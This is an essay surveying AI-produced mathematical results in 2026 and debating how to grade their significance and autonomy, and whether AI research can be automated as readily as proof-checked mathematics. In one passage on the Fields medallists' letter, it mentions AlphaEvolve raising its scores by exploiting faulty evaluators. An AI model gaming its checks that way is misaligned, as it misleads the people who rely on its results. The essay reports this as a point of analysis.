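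Bloom's own example shows that a major result doesn't need a new method. The unit distance disproof combined known ideas, but it introduced people in combinatorics to class field theory, a deep part of number theory that few of them had used.

Another measure is whether other mathematicians use a result, but this can favour minor results at first. The argument for problem 728 soon settled two closely related problems, while Sawin ran into obstacles when he tried to extend the unit distance method.

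Mathematicians can also use a result without understanding why it is true. They have proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". A correct proof of the hypothesis would make all of them unconditional, even if nobody could yet explain why the proof works. In AlphaEvolve's work on the arithmetic Kakeya problem, by contrast, the new bounds mattered less than the general theorem that people drew from its examples.

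A problem's fame is an unreliable guide to a result's importance, because one famous name can cover several questions. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture works only for three or more variables and leaves open the two-variable case, which experts care about most. The headline "Jacobian conjecture disproved" was accurate but made the result sound more decisive than it was.

Bloom expects the importance of a solution to become clear only after years or decades, as it does for work by people. Litt, who helped Epoch AI choose its problems, says that when a model sets a new record on a problem, mathematicians can tell only afterwards whether it did something new or just used more computing power. Any ranking of the 2026 results is therefore provisional.

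### Published scales

Epoch AI sorts the problems in its collection into four classes:

- **Moderately Interesting:** someone posed the problem at least ten years ago, and at least two independent teams have worked on it.
- **Solid Result:** a strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical paper solved problems like this, but few people outside the subfield would take much notice.
- **Major Advance:** a typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would probably take the time to understand an outline of the solution.
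- **Breakthrough:** a typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it, and it could be one of the year's best results.

The upper classes are based on how far interest in a solution would spread beyond specialists. This is easier to agree on than depth, but someone has to predict the interest before a solution exists. Epoch AI says it chose the lower class when in doubt, because downgrading a problem after someone had solved it would be disappointing.

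Brian and Larson's problem was in the lowest class when GPT-5.4 Pro solved it. According to the change log in *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI removed the problem altogether in July 2026, having decided in hindsight that it did not meet the minimum standard. The problem was only seven years old, so by the definition above it should not have qualified. But if evaluators routinely downgraded problems after AI solved them, no AI result would ever count as important.

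Bloom's lists of Erdős problems partly avoid this danger. He put the unit distance problem in his top ten before OpenAI announced the disproof, so nobody could say he changed his opinion of it because of who solved it. But that list and his selection for FrontierMath Erdős both depend heavily on his own taste, and he says tastes differ widely, even among the three mathematicians on Epoch AI's editorial board.

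Epoch AI's collection also leaves out most of mathematics, because a program must be able to check every answer. Dan Romik, the third member of the board, notes that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis could meet this requirement but a proof could not. The collection therefore could not include the year's most celebrated result. Romik also predicted in July that for at least the next year, any breakthrough proofs by AI would be fairly short and would mostly be counterexamples or rare objects. Within four months, Alpöge and Claude contradicted this prediction by proving a general statement in 17 million lines of Lean.

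### Separating importance from autonomy

None of these classes indicates how much of the work AI did. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, by Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed two grades for each result. One records whether the mathematics came mainly from people, from people and AI together, or essentially from AI alone. The other has five levels of significance: negligible novelty, minor novelty, publishable research, major advance and landmark breakthrough. In February 2026 the team placed none of its own results in the top two levels.

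One of those results shows why two grades are useful. Google DeepMind's researchers asked Aletheia to calculate certain constants called eigenweights, and it produced the mathematical content of a whole paper without help. The high grade for autonomy reflects who did the calculation, not how much the answer matters. The grade therefore doesn't support as much praise as the result gets in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, which presents the work as a conceptual discovery, because Aletheia recognised a connection with another field, and as a sign that AI has become a "research partner".

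*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also separates autonomy from significance, and separates both from reliability and the range of subjects a system can handle. Its autonomy scale runs from 0 to 5 and covers the whole research process. At level 1, a system carries out one bounded task. At level 4, it forms its own subsidiary questions and hypotheses within a broad area that people choose. The unit distance disproof was autonomous and major, but it arguably belongs near level 1 because OpenAI gave the model a single, fully formulated question.

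Even the simpler question of who did the mathematics can be impossible to answer. In August 2026 Epoch AI recorded a solution to a problem about the Mathieu group M₂₃, a collection of 10,200,960 symmetries. The question was whether some polynomial with rational coefficients has roots with exactly these symmetries. The solvers had used AI heavily, and one of them said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI first credited only people, because its rules let it credit AI only for fully autonomous solutions. In September it added a "human + AI" label for problems where AI was instrumental but not autonomous.

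### Tao's caveats

Tao maintains a public wiki of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, and he warns readers not to treat it as a benchmark. The problems differ enormously in difficulty, and it is hard to know in advance which ones are easy. A problem listed as open may already have a published solution, as problem 397 did, or its wording may be faulty, as it was in problem 124. People also report successes far more often than failures, so readers can't calculate a success rate from the wiki. A correct AI proof may also lack what a good paper by a person would normally include, such as a comparison with earlier work and an explanation of what the method can and can't do.

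Jiang and colleagues counted the wiki's entries using data up to 30 June 2026. About 60 were for AI working without significant human involvement, with no comparable earlier work identified, and well over 100 were for collaborations with people. These totals show that AI is now widely used on such problems. But they count a famous problem and a forgotten one equally, so a higher total would not necessarily mean more important results.

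### Seven results compared

The table lists seven results by date. An asterisk marks placements that are the present author's judgement, and the others come from the people or organisations named.

| Result | Autonomy | Significance | Main reason for the significance grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, 2025 | Joint* | Minor* | AlphaEvolve improved a record by one |
| Erdős problem 728, January 2026 | Autonomous, "more or less" (Tao) | Minor (Liu) | Known methods were enough |
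| Brian and Larson's hypergraph problem, 2026 | Autonomous (Epoch AI) | Minor (Epoch AI) | It fell below the minimum standard in hindsight |
| Unit distance problem, May 2026 | Autonomous (Epoch AI) | Major (Alon and colleagues) | Many experts had tried, and the proof linked two fields |
| Jacobian counterexample, July 2026 | Joint* | Major, but less so than its fame suggests* | The two-variable case is still open |
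| Navier–Stokes with an outside force, September 2026 | Autonomous* | Major* | It answers an official Millennium question, if correct |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Joint (Alpöge) | Major (Maynard) | It settles a central question about prime numbers |

These results become more significant through 2026, but the AI systems do not become more autonomous. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle had less mathematical help with problem 728 than Claude had with the Riemann hypothesis, where Alpöge helped to choose the approach. The Riemann proof, though impressive, is therefore not evidence that AI is becoming more independent. Seven selected cases can't establish a trend, and a different selection might show a clearer pattern.

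The grades for Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are also the easiest to dispute, because they are based more on the answer than on the explanation. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł, who told Quanta Magazine that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the Riemann proof "doesn't answer it at all". Maynard thinks the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics, but only once people properly understand it.

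### Is solving problems the aim of mathematics?

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists published an open letter. Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) gives the text and lists the signatories, who include Tao, Maynard and Hairer. The medallists agree that language models can now solve major problems in many fields. They object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark, because they believe this harms mathematics.

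They argue that mathematicians valued famous problems because, until recently, solving one required a new idea, so a solution was a reliable sign that understanding had improved. Mathematicians then spent years simplifying the idea, teaching it and connecting it with others. AI can produce the solution without these later steps, so the number of solved problems is no longer a reliable measure of understanding. A company that pushes this number up may be raising the score without serving its purpose, as AlphaEvolve did with its faulty evaluators.

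The medallists add that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy "fertile ground" for new ideas. Supervisors often give students problems mainly to develop their skills, and an AI system can now solve many of these before the students do. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* raises a similar worry about the supply of new questions. Good conjectures are scarce, and new ones tend to come from people who have struggled with the old ones and learned which ideas are promising.

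Gowers, who did not sign the letter, gives a good example of learning from failure. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He began with the differences between consecutive cubes, hoping to show that none of them was itself a cube. He then took the differences of those differences. If we do this with the first five cubes and repeat it once more, we get:

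- Cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- First differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- Second differences: 12, 18, 24
- Third differences: 6, 6

Every entry in the last row is 3!, or 3 × 2 × 1. Gowers noticed that nth powers always lead to n! in this way. He didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but when he later studied polynomials he understood them much better than he otherwise would have. If a machine had given him the proof, he would have had no reason to look for such patterns.

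Gowers refused to sign the letter because he doesn't accept that understanding is the aim and problem-solving only a tool. He thinks mathematicians range from those who seek understanding in order to solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand. The letter, in his view, could make the attitude of many mathematicians, including him, seem wrong. His objection to the wording is fair, but most of the practical worry remains, since mathematicians who love solving problems also lose something when a machine solves them first.

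### Can people study the proofs afterwards?

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that they can. He points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, including the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof took decades and covers thousands of pages. Interpreting an AI proof may take a group of people, and he thinks this could usefully force them to decide what is worth understanding. Litt also cares more about what people understand than about where a proof came from. According to Monitor.hr's *Samo da se ne preračuna*, he argues that we should be delighted if AI can solve a problem for the price of a good dinner.

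Experience so far partly supports this reply. Nine mathematicians simplified the unit distance proof, and Sawin then improved it. Defector reports that the Riemann proof soon shrank from 17 million lines of Lean to 300,000, or 76,000 with extreme compression. It also reports that Fields medallists were starting to understand the proof. Progress on Navier–Stokes has been slower. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Maynard told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof.

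Most problems, though, aren't famous enough to attract volunteers. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in one day. If an expert needed 40 hours to understand each one, understanding all of them would take 28,880 hours, or more than 14 years of full-time work. The medallists' concern about pace is therefore more convincing than their concern about any single proof. AI could reduce the backlog by writing better explanations, as it helped people do for problem 728, and the medallists say it could speed up genuine understanding. In September OpenAI set up a group of mathematicians, including Hairer, to help review and share its results. OpenAI said the group would not advise on how fast the company pursues new results.

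M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but also criticizes mathematicians. In the other response on Proofs and Prompts, he notes that universities and journals have long rewarded people for the number of papers they produce. He finds it strange to build such a system and then blame machines for doing well in it. If he is right, mathematicians could fix part of the problem by giving more credit for explanation.

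### Capability and value to mathematics

An AI proof can be strong evidence of what AI can do even if it teaches mathematicians nothing. The medallists' letter is about value to mathematics, and its first paragraph concedes the point about capability. Sceptics who cite the letter as evidence that AI results are unimpressive have misread it. Answering the medallists by pointing to harder problems that AI has solved would be just as wrong, since they would regard those as more results of the same kind.

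Gowers's group in Cambridge tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people find proofs. Language models now prove such theorems without the group's insights, which has removed one of the main reasons for the project. He still thinks it is worthwhile to understand how people find proofs.

Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding and usefulness can't be separated, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. This argument is stronger than the appeal to curiosity because it applies even to people who only want answers. For example, a company with thousands of correct theorems that nobody understands might not know which question to give its agents next.

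Cohn's argument is about people, so it would be much weaker if AI systems could choose good questions themselves. The cases in the table aren't evidence of whether they can, because people chose the problem in all seven. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) asks whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. Mathematicians interviewed for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, in Timothy Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, rejected the comparison, even those who expected AI to surpass people at every mathematical task. A chess player always knows what counts as winning, but mathematicians have to decide which theorems are worth having.

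## Whether mathematics is easier to automate than other research

Lean can check whether a proof is correct, though no program can determine which theorems are worth proving. Some people who follow AI progress think automatic proof checking is enough to make mathematics far easier to automate than most other work. If they are right, the large mathematical results of 2026 are weaker evidence of progress toward automated research than they seem.

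### Jacob Hilton's forecast

Jacob Hilton, a former set theorist who works at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, wrote *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (Hilton, 2025) soon after AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. He thought it plausible that for several years in the late 2020s or early 2030s, AI would be "vastly superhuman" at mathematics but worse than people at most white-collar jobs. By "vastly superhuman" he meant that if a human mathematician could find an informal proof in about ten years, the AI could settle the problem with a formal proof or disproof in a couple of hours.

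Hilton's main reason was that programs can easily check mathematical work. Where such a check existed, as in board games and video games, researchers needed relatively little effort to build AI that beat every person. Mathematics seemed to be following the same path, since AI had gone from struggling with primary-school problems to olympiad gold in four years. Progress was much slower in work such as running a small business, where it is hard to tell whether a decision was good. Companies might have to collect expensive data from long projects to train AI for such work, and he thought this could put its automation two to five years or more behind that of mathematics.

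He also extrapolated the revenue of AI companies, which he put at about 0.01% of world output. If revenue grew tenfold in four years, as OpenAI projected for itself, and tenfold again in the next four, it would reach about 1% of world output by 2033. Hilton considered this forecast very optimistic by ordinary standards, but it would leave most of the economy to people.

### How a cheap check trains a model

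Hilton's argument depends on *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. With a proof checker, it works roughly like this:

1. The model writes many attempts at one problem. They differ because the program picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities.
2. The checker gives each attempt a 1 if the proof is correct and a 0 if it isn't.
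3. The training program adjusts the model so that the choices in successful attempts become more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.
4. The program moves to another problem and repeats the process.

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, so training usually has something to reward. If its chance is one in a million, all 64 attempts will almost certainly fail and it will learn nothing. It also learns nothing from a problem it always solves. Training therefore needs a steady supply of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard.

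The checker must also be reliable. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts are correct, and the checker passes every correct attempt but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it will reward 100 correct ones and 495 wrong ones, so 83% of the rewards will go to wrong attempts. Lean would reject all 495. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) cites this reliability as the motivation for training models to write formal proofs, because the models' ordinary solutions often contain errors and can't be checked automatically.

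Hilton thought that a fixed collection of problems people have solved would not be enough for AI to go beyond human ability. AI companies would also need a way to generate new problems that resemble the mathematics people care about and gradually get harder, and a reliable way to translate ordinary mathematics into a formal language such as Lean. He expected both to be achievable.

Translating mathematics into a formal language can take a lot of work, however. In one example from a presentation by the Topos Institute (2026), a mathematical research organisation, the formal version of a single theorem needed 39 definitions and lemmas, while the whole original paper had only 19. Someone also has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original, a need that has often arisen with the Erdős problems.

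A check that is easy to run also helps after training, because the model can use it to correct its own work until the work passes. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, suggests that this second benefit is very large. (SWE stands for software engineering.) AI systems do much better on tasks they can easily check themselves than on tasks that only their developers can check during training. The gap between tasks that only developers can check and tasks that are hard for anyone to check seems much smaller.

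Even in mathematics, a check only at the end of a long attempt provides little guidance. If one attempt takes 10,000 tokens and another takes a million, each still gets a single score of 1 or 0, so the longer one provides a hundredth as much feedback per token. Lean can reduce this problem by checking the lemmas in a long proof separately, but its checks don't show whether a correct lemma will be useful.

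### Did events follow the forecast?

In 2025 Hilton considered vastly superhuman mathematical AI a serious possibility within four to eight years, or between 2029 and 2033. About a year later, in the essay *The future of human mathematics*, he wrote that he had, if anything, underestimated the pace, and that he now expected AI to be superhuman at theorem proving and other purely formal problems before the end of the decade. In the same essay he imagines people choosing between a 10% chance of settling one famous conjecture and a 1% chance of settling the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge announced his proof of it in November 2026.

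By December 2026 AI had met part of Hilton's original standard. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, so it was probably harder than anything one person could have proved in ten years. But Alpöge helped to choose the approach, and OpenAI's agents took 88 hours on Navier–Stokes instead of two. AI was also far from solving every problem it was given. At the end of October, 51 of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős were still unsolved, though some may need more than ten years of a mathematician's time.

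A participant in the discussion of Hilton's forecast recalled an earlier one, L Rudolf L's *A history of the future*. In this scenario, published in February 2025, Google DeepMind solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 or 2026, with little immediate effect outside mathematics. If its Navier–Stokes proof is correct, OpenAI has solved one instead. The solution in the scenario comes from a search that uses tricks specific to one area of mathematics, while many of the actual 2026 results came from models built for general use.

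None of these results tests the other half of Hilton's forecast, that most office work will lag years behind. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is compatible with either a long or a short lag.

### Would the skill stay in mathematics?

The most important reply to Hilton appears to be by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, judging by its arguments and another participant's reference to "Ryan". Greenblatt pointed out that other work besides mathematics is easy to check. An AI that was superhuman at everything easy to check could do many programming tasks and some small experiments, which would speed up AI research. He guessed that fully automating research engineering might make AI progress three times faster, though full automation would also require skill at some tasks with no clear-cut check.

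Hilton had explicitly left this effect out of his forecast. Greenblatt accepted the forecast on those terms but thought its conclusion might depend largely on the omission. He agreed more strongly with a version in which AI is vastly superhuman at mathematics for several years before it can fully automate AI research. Both men therefore expected mathematics to be automated before other research, but they differed over how much would change in between.

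They also differed over how AI had become good at mathematics. Greenblatt guessed that the olympiad systems were trained with AI that could check proofs written in ordinary language, rather than with formal proofs. If such checking became reliable, the same method might work for software and other fields. Hilton agreed about the olympiad systems but thought this training still relied on problems with known answers, which would not be available beyond human ability.

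OpenAI said that its olympiad model used new techniques for "hard-to-verify tasks". A sceptic quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* objected that mathematical proofs are not a good example of such tasks. The objection is mostly right. Checking a written proof can take an expert a long time, but the proof is either correct or not, unlike a business plan.

*Yrimon's Shortform* was more optimistic about other fields, arguing that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. For example, people can recognise a good painting without being able to paint one. A model that judged its own answers well could then keep improving without outside data. Google DeepMind's experience with Aletheia is a reason for caution, since its verifier approved 137 fundamentally wrong answers even in mathematics, where right answers exist.

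Progress in mathematics may carry over to other research partly because the same models now do both. In January 2026 Clark, in *Import AI 442*, described a shift from highly specialised mathematics systems to general-purpose models. Improving a model that writes both proofs and software may help with both. Hilton accepted that mathematical training might already be improving other abilities, but he expected less transfer as AI moved beyond human level and came to depend on specialist intuitions. Specialised mathematical ability transfers little in people, and he thought AI was generally worse at transfer than people are.

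Another participant pointed to the *Curry–Howard correspondence*, a logical connection between proofs and programs. A proof of "if A, then B" corresponds to a program that takes evidence for A and returns evidence for B. On this view, a superhuman mathematician would almost by definition be a superhuman programmer. But the correspondence applies only when someone has stated exactly what the program must do. We can define exactly what it means to sort a list, but nobody can define a helpful chat assistant that precisely.

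Mathematics might also help AI research more directly. Proenca, replying to Hilton, speculated that it could yield a theory of why neural networks learn so well, so that people could design them from principles instead of by trial and error. Better theory might also produce faster training methods. GPT-5's theorem about gradient descent is still far from this, because it applies only to convex functions, and the functions that companies minimise when training large models are not convex.

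### A lemma and a training method compared

Following two small projects through the stages of research makes the difference between mathematics and AI research more concrete. One is to prove the lemma from problem 728 that limits how many times a prime can divide C(m + k, k). The other is to find a better rule for changing the step size of gradient descent during training, so that a model reaches the same quality with less computation.

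**Choosing a question** is easy in both cases. The larger proof shows which lemma is missing, and any AI company wants cheaper training. The choice may even be easier in AI research than in pure mathematics, because AI research often has a practical goal that everyone accepts.

**Finding an approach** is harder for the training rule. Number theorists know many ways to count factors of a prime, and they may learn from a failed argument why it failed. A training team can think of hundreds of plausible rules, but theory excludes few of them.

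**Carrying it out** may take a page of mathematics or a page of code, and AI can write either quickly.

The projects differ most in checking. The amounts in the table are invented but give a reasonable idea of the differences in scale.

| | Lemma in Lean | Training rule on a small model | Training rule on a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a test | A few cents | $1,000 | $10 million |
| Delay | Seconds or minutes | One day | Two months |
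| Noise | None; the same file always gets the same verdict | Large compared with a typical improvement | Hard to measure, because few companies would repeat the run |
| Clarity of success | Complete, once someone has confirmed the statement | A better average score, which may not carry over to larger models | A better or cheaper model, though other changes may deserve the credit |

The noise makes even the small tests expensive. Suppose the new rule raises a small model's average score by 0.2 percentage points, but scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If we run the old and new rules once each, the old rule will score higher about 36% of the time. To reduce this to about 2%, we need 32 runs of each, at a total cost of $64,000. The same 64 runs on a large model would cost $640 million.

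**Explaining** matters more for the lemma, since the company can use its training rule without a theory.

**Deciding what comes next** requires more judgement in the training project. After a failed proof, the system can try again. One participant in the Hilton discussion thought this might matter as much as easy checking, because failed attempts do no harm in mathematics, which is rarely true elsewhere. After a failed training run, the team has to decide whether the idea was bad, the code was wrong or the result was bad luck, and each further test costs money. Good judgement about which experiments to run, which researchers often call *taste*, is therefore most valuable where tests are expensive. In mathematics, AI can partly make up for poor taste by making more attempts.

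Some AI research resembles the lemma. Redwood Research gives several examples, such as writing a faster version of an experiment from an exact specification, where the AI can compare its code with a slow version known to be correct. Another is testing different prompts or harnesses against a cheap and accurate benchmark. But Redwood judges that most research at AI companies needs either expensive tests or considerable taste. Skill at only the easily checked part would speed up research moderately, until something else limited progress.

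In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, which is about research on keeping AI systems safe, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating work that people can evaluate with formal methods or experiments. He contrasts this with "conceptual" research, which can't be evaluated in either way. The lemma can be checked with formal methods, and the training rule with experiments. AI research is therefore harder to check than a proof, but usually much easier to check than an argument about what a safe AI system should value.

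### Clark: AI research as engineering

Clark thinks AI research is mostly like building with Lego, rather than like discovering general relativity. Researchers take a system that works well, increase its data or computing power, see what breaks, fix it and scale up again. They also run many variations of earlier experiments, and have long had programs that choose some of them.

Clark's examples of radical ideas in AI research are the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Such ideas are rare, and he expects AI to be able to keep improving itself without them, though more slowly than if it could also produce them. On this view, AI doesn't need to make mathematical discoveries to automate AI research, but such discoveries suggest that it may be able to supply the rare ideas too.

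When Clark wrote this in early May 2026, he did not think AI could yet invent radical new ideas, partly because it had produced no more impressive insight since Move 37, a famous Go move from 2016. He thought this was a slightly bad sign. The unit distance disproof, announced later that month, makes this point much weaker.

Clark is probably right that most AI research needs no radical ideas, but methodical work can still be expensive to check. Finding out what breaks when a system grows, for example, requires paying for a larger run. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, host Dwarkesh Patel says he has long expected shortages of computing power and human expert data to slow AI that improves itself. In mathematics, a proof checker can replace some of the expert data, but testing a new training method on a large model still takes computing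 power.

Another objection is that only senior researchers know an AI company's systems well enough to fit a new idea into them. Redwood gives Clark some support here. It observes that much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so AI systems that worked like very fast engineers with mediocre taste could still speed up progress greatly. People would supply the ideas and some of the judgement, and AI would carry out months of work on its own.

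### Benson-Tilsen: easy and hard examples of "research"

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, objects to treating "research" as one kind of ability. He compares it with programming, which includes both adjusting a web page and inventing a new algorithm. A system that can do the first may be far from able to do the second. The first useful examples of an activity are generally not its most powerful ones, so AI that does some research may not be close to doing research that transforms a field.

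He made this argument when asked whether AI solutions to open problems, including Erdős problem 1051, had changed his mind. He said they had changed it very little, though he had not evaluated the results himself. In an earlier exchange about AlphaEvolve, he said he would expect many gains on problems with algebraic structure that a search can work through, but he did not think such gains revealed much about general intelligence. He would be more impressed if AI systems invented mathematical concepts. If mathematicians began to take many concepts directly from the reasoning of language models and build new theory on them, he would find it surprising and perhaps alarming, though not conclusive.

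The 2026 results come closer to passing this test, but none clearly does. Jared Lichtman, an expert on sets in which no number divides another, said that GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to Erdős problem 1196 belonged in "The Book", Erdős's imaginary collection of perfect proofs. He was praising a proof rather than a new concept. The unit distance disproof combined known ideas, and experts are still working out what is new in the Riemann proof.

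Another forum participant proposed a stricter test of invention, in which an AI system would start with only the basic axioms of set theory, with no human mathematics in its training, and work up to hard olympiad problems. AM had a similar starting point, but Lenat's rules gave it much human guidance about what to look for.

Benson-Tilsen's objection is a good reason not to infer general intelligence from a list of solved problems. It is weaker against Clark, who claims only that ordinary research and engineering are enough to improve AI. If Clark is right, AI could automate much of AI research before it can do the kind of work Benson-Tilsen has in mind.

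### Is choosing a question harder than answering it?

One reply to Hilton was that mathematicians are often held back less by "can you prove x?" than by "what do you want to prove?", and no program can check an answer to the second question. In July 2025, Willison had quoted Litt making a related point, that "unclear rewards" were among the obstacles to autonomous mathematics. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Litt asks whether AI speeds up research if it helps people find "lemma 3.7" in a paper but doesn't help them have a good idea.

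Cheap answers could make good questions somewhat easier to find. Another participant asked what people would do with Hilton's superhuman mathematician if it cost $1 per query. Instead of working on each conjecture for months, a researcher could test a thousand for $1,000 and concentrate on the surprising answers. But someone would still have to notice which answers were surprising. AM could also investigate many questions easily, but its choices got worse as it moved away from its starting concepts.

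The choice of question may matter less for practical uses. One participant suggested that engineers could state their designs as mathematical problems and test dozens of prototypes a day for $1,000, instead of spending six months and $50,000 on each. The first participant did not know of an industry where this would work, but another suggested protein design. In such a field, engineers would choose questions based on the product they need.

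### Where the disagreement lies

All four main positions are consistent with AI solving more mathematical problems, so further solutions will do little to decide between them. The table lists evidence that would be more useful. Its last column is inferred from each person's argument.

| | What he expects | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hilton | AI surpasses people at formal mathematics by 2030 but may lag at most office work for several years | AI becomes equally good at work with slow, unclear feedback at about the same time |
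| Greenblatt | Skill at easily checked tasks speeds up AI research before AI can do all of it | AI takes over those tasks and progress hardly speeds up |
| Clark | AI automates its own development mainly through engineering | AI does nearly all the engineering, but progress stalls for lack of new ideas |
| Benson-Tilsen | AI can solve many problems without being close to general intelligence | Mathematicians build new theories on many concepts that AI invented |

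Hilton and Greenblatt disagree mainly about how far skill at easily checked work will carry over to other work. Clark and Benson-Tilsen disagree less than they seem to, because Clark asks what is enough to improve AI, while Benson-Tilsen asks what would show general intelligence.

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Builds AI* that AI is already integral to research at leading companies, and that some observers see this as a sign that full automation is coming. Clark and Redwood both take that possibility seriously, but Clark puts the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, while Redwood puts it slightly below 30%. Redwood gives more weight to expensive tests and AI's poor research taste, which it expects will take at least several years to match that of the best researchers at the current rate of progress.

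## What AI systems have done in AI research

The direct evidence available by November 2026 on how much AI contributes to AI research seems contradictory at first. By August, AI systems had contributed little to public contests to train models faster, but according to an outside review, AI had helped Anthropic roughly double the pace at which its models improve.

### Software flaws, theorems and algorithms

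For its August survey, METR plotted public records of discoveries and checked whether the pace changed around January 2026. The clearest change was in software security, where people and AI systems search programs for flaws attackers could use.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Linked to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported flaws in cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 |
| Reported flaws in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 6 | 39 by 5 August | At least 18 |
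| Reported flaws in the Firefox browser | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 |
| New combinatorics preprints per month | 368 on average | 743 in July | Unknown |

The counts probably overstate the gain in security, because many of the new flaws are unimportant. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws linked to AI had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. The security company VulnCheck counted 45% more known flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws that attackers had used. That gap may shrink, since attacks often come months after a discovery.

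METR thought that discovery in mathematics had probably accelerated too, but found this harder to measure. The number of preprints is a poor measure of their value, so METR also checked five published lists of open problems. AI helped solve three of those problems in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture. For the Erdős problems, METR had to guess the date of each solution from the paper cited on Bloom's website, although Bloom warns against using the site this way. The resulting timeline also shows an increase in 2024 that METR can't explain. METR's lists still show six of the seven Millennium problems as open, so they count neither the Navier–Stokes proof nor the Riemann proof. Including these would strengthen the case for an acceleration.

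The seven series in which METR found no clear acceleration all concern optimisation, where people try to improve an algorithm as measured by a fixed score. One series tracks ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication. Multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes roughly n^ω operations. The obvious method has ω = 3, so doubling n multiplies the work by 8. Strassen's 1969 method reduced this factor to 7, which corresponds to ω ≈ 2.807.

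By 1990 mathematicians had lowered the upper bound on ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, to 2.3755. At that exponent, doubling the matrix size n multiplies the work by about 5.19. The six improvements after 2010, all proved by people, only lowered the bound from 2.3737 to 2.371339, which reduces that factor to 5.17. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications corresponds to an exponent of about 2.79, far above the record.

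An AI system built by the company Hiverge set a record in the CIFAR-10 contest, where entrants train a program to recognise small pictures with 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one chip. It cut the previous record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, to roughly two seconds. METR notes that earlier entrants had made improvements of similar size without AI.

### Possible reasons for the difference

METR suggests four possible explanations. People may have spent more on AI searches for software flaws. In April, for example, Anthropic announced it would donate up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing them. AI may also be better at some kinds of discovery than others, AI companies may keep their best algorithms secret, and the data in some fields may be too poor to show an acceleration. METR used AI agents to collect and analyse all the data, and it expects some mistakes remain despite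 its checks.

One likely difference between finding flaws in large programs and optimising algorithms is how much remains to be found. Large programs contain many flaws that nobody has looked for, while hundreds of people have already spent years improving some of the algorithms in METR's series. Easy checking can't be the whole explanation, because optimisation is also easy to check by timing a training run or counting a chess program's wins.

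METR's *Notes* page, which lists such work, had no newer comparison as of 22 November. We can learn more from one of the seven series, because its contestants publish every improvement.

### The nanoGPT contest

In the nanoGPT contest, entrants compete to train a small language model in the least time until it predicts unfamiliar text with a fixed level of accuracy. Everyone uses the same eight chips, so the time can fall only if someone finds a better way to train. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes over 77 records. In April, METR (2026) classified those records.

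Most of this 31-fold speedup came from existing ideas. Techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, and adapted techniques made it another 3 times faster. Ideas invented during the contest made it another 1.6 times faster. The best known of these is Muon, a new rule for adjusting the model during training, which cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2, later adopted Muon, so work on a tiny model can sometimes help in training the most advanced ones.

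Four of the 77 records credited an AI system, and by August a fifth record did too. One system merged two operations so that the chip didn't have to store an intermediate result, which saved about 0.9%. Another noticed that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the first four as a deep idea.

This is weak evidence that AI has shallower ideas than people, because most recent human records were also small and there are only four examples. Each of the four was credited to a person as well as an AI, and the teams did not say how many attempts had failed. AI may also have contributed to records that don't mention it. Progress was slow from January to August 2025 and has been steady since September, and METR thinks unreported AI use could be part of the reason.

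### The apple-picking model

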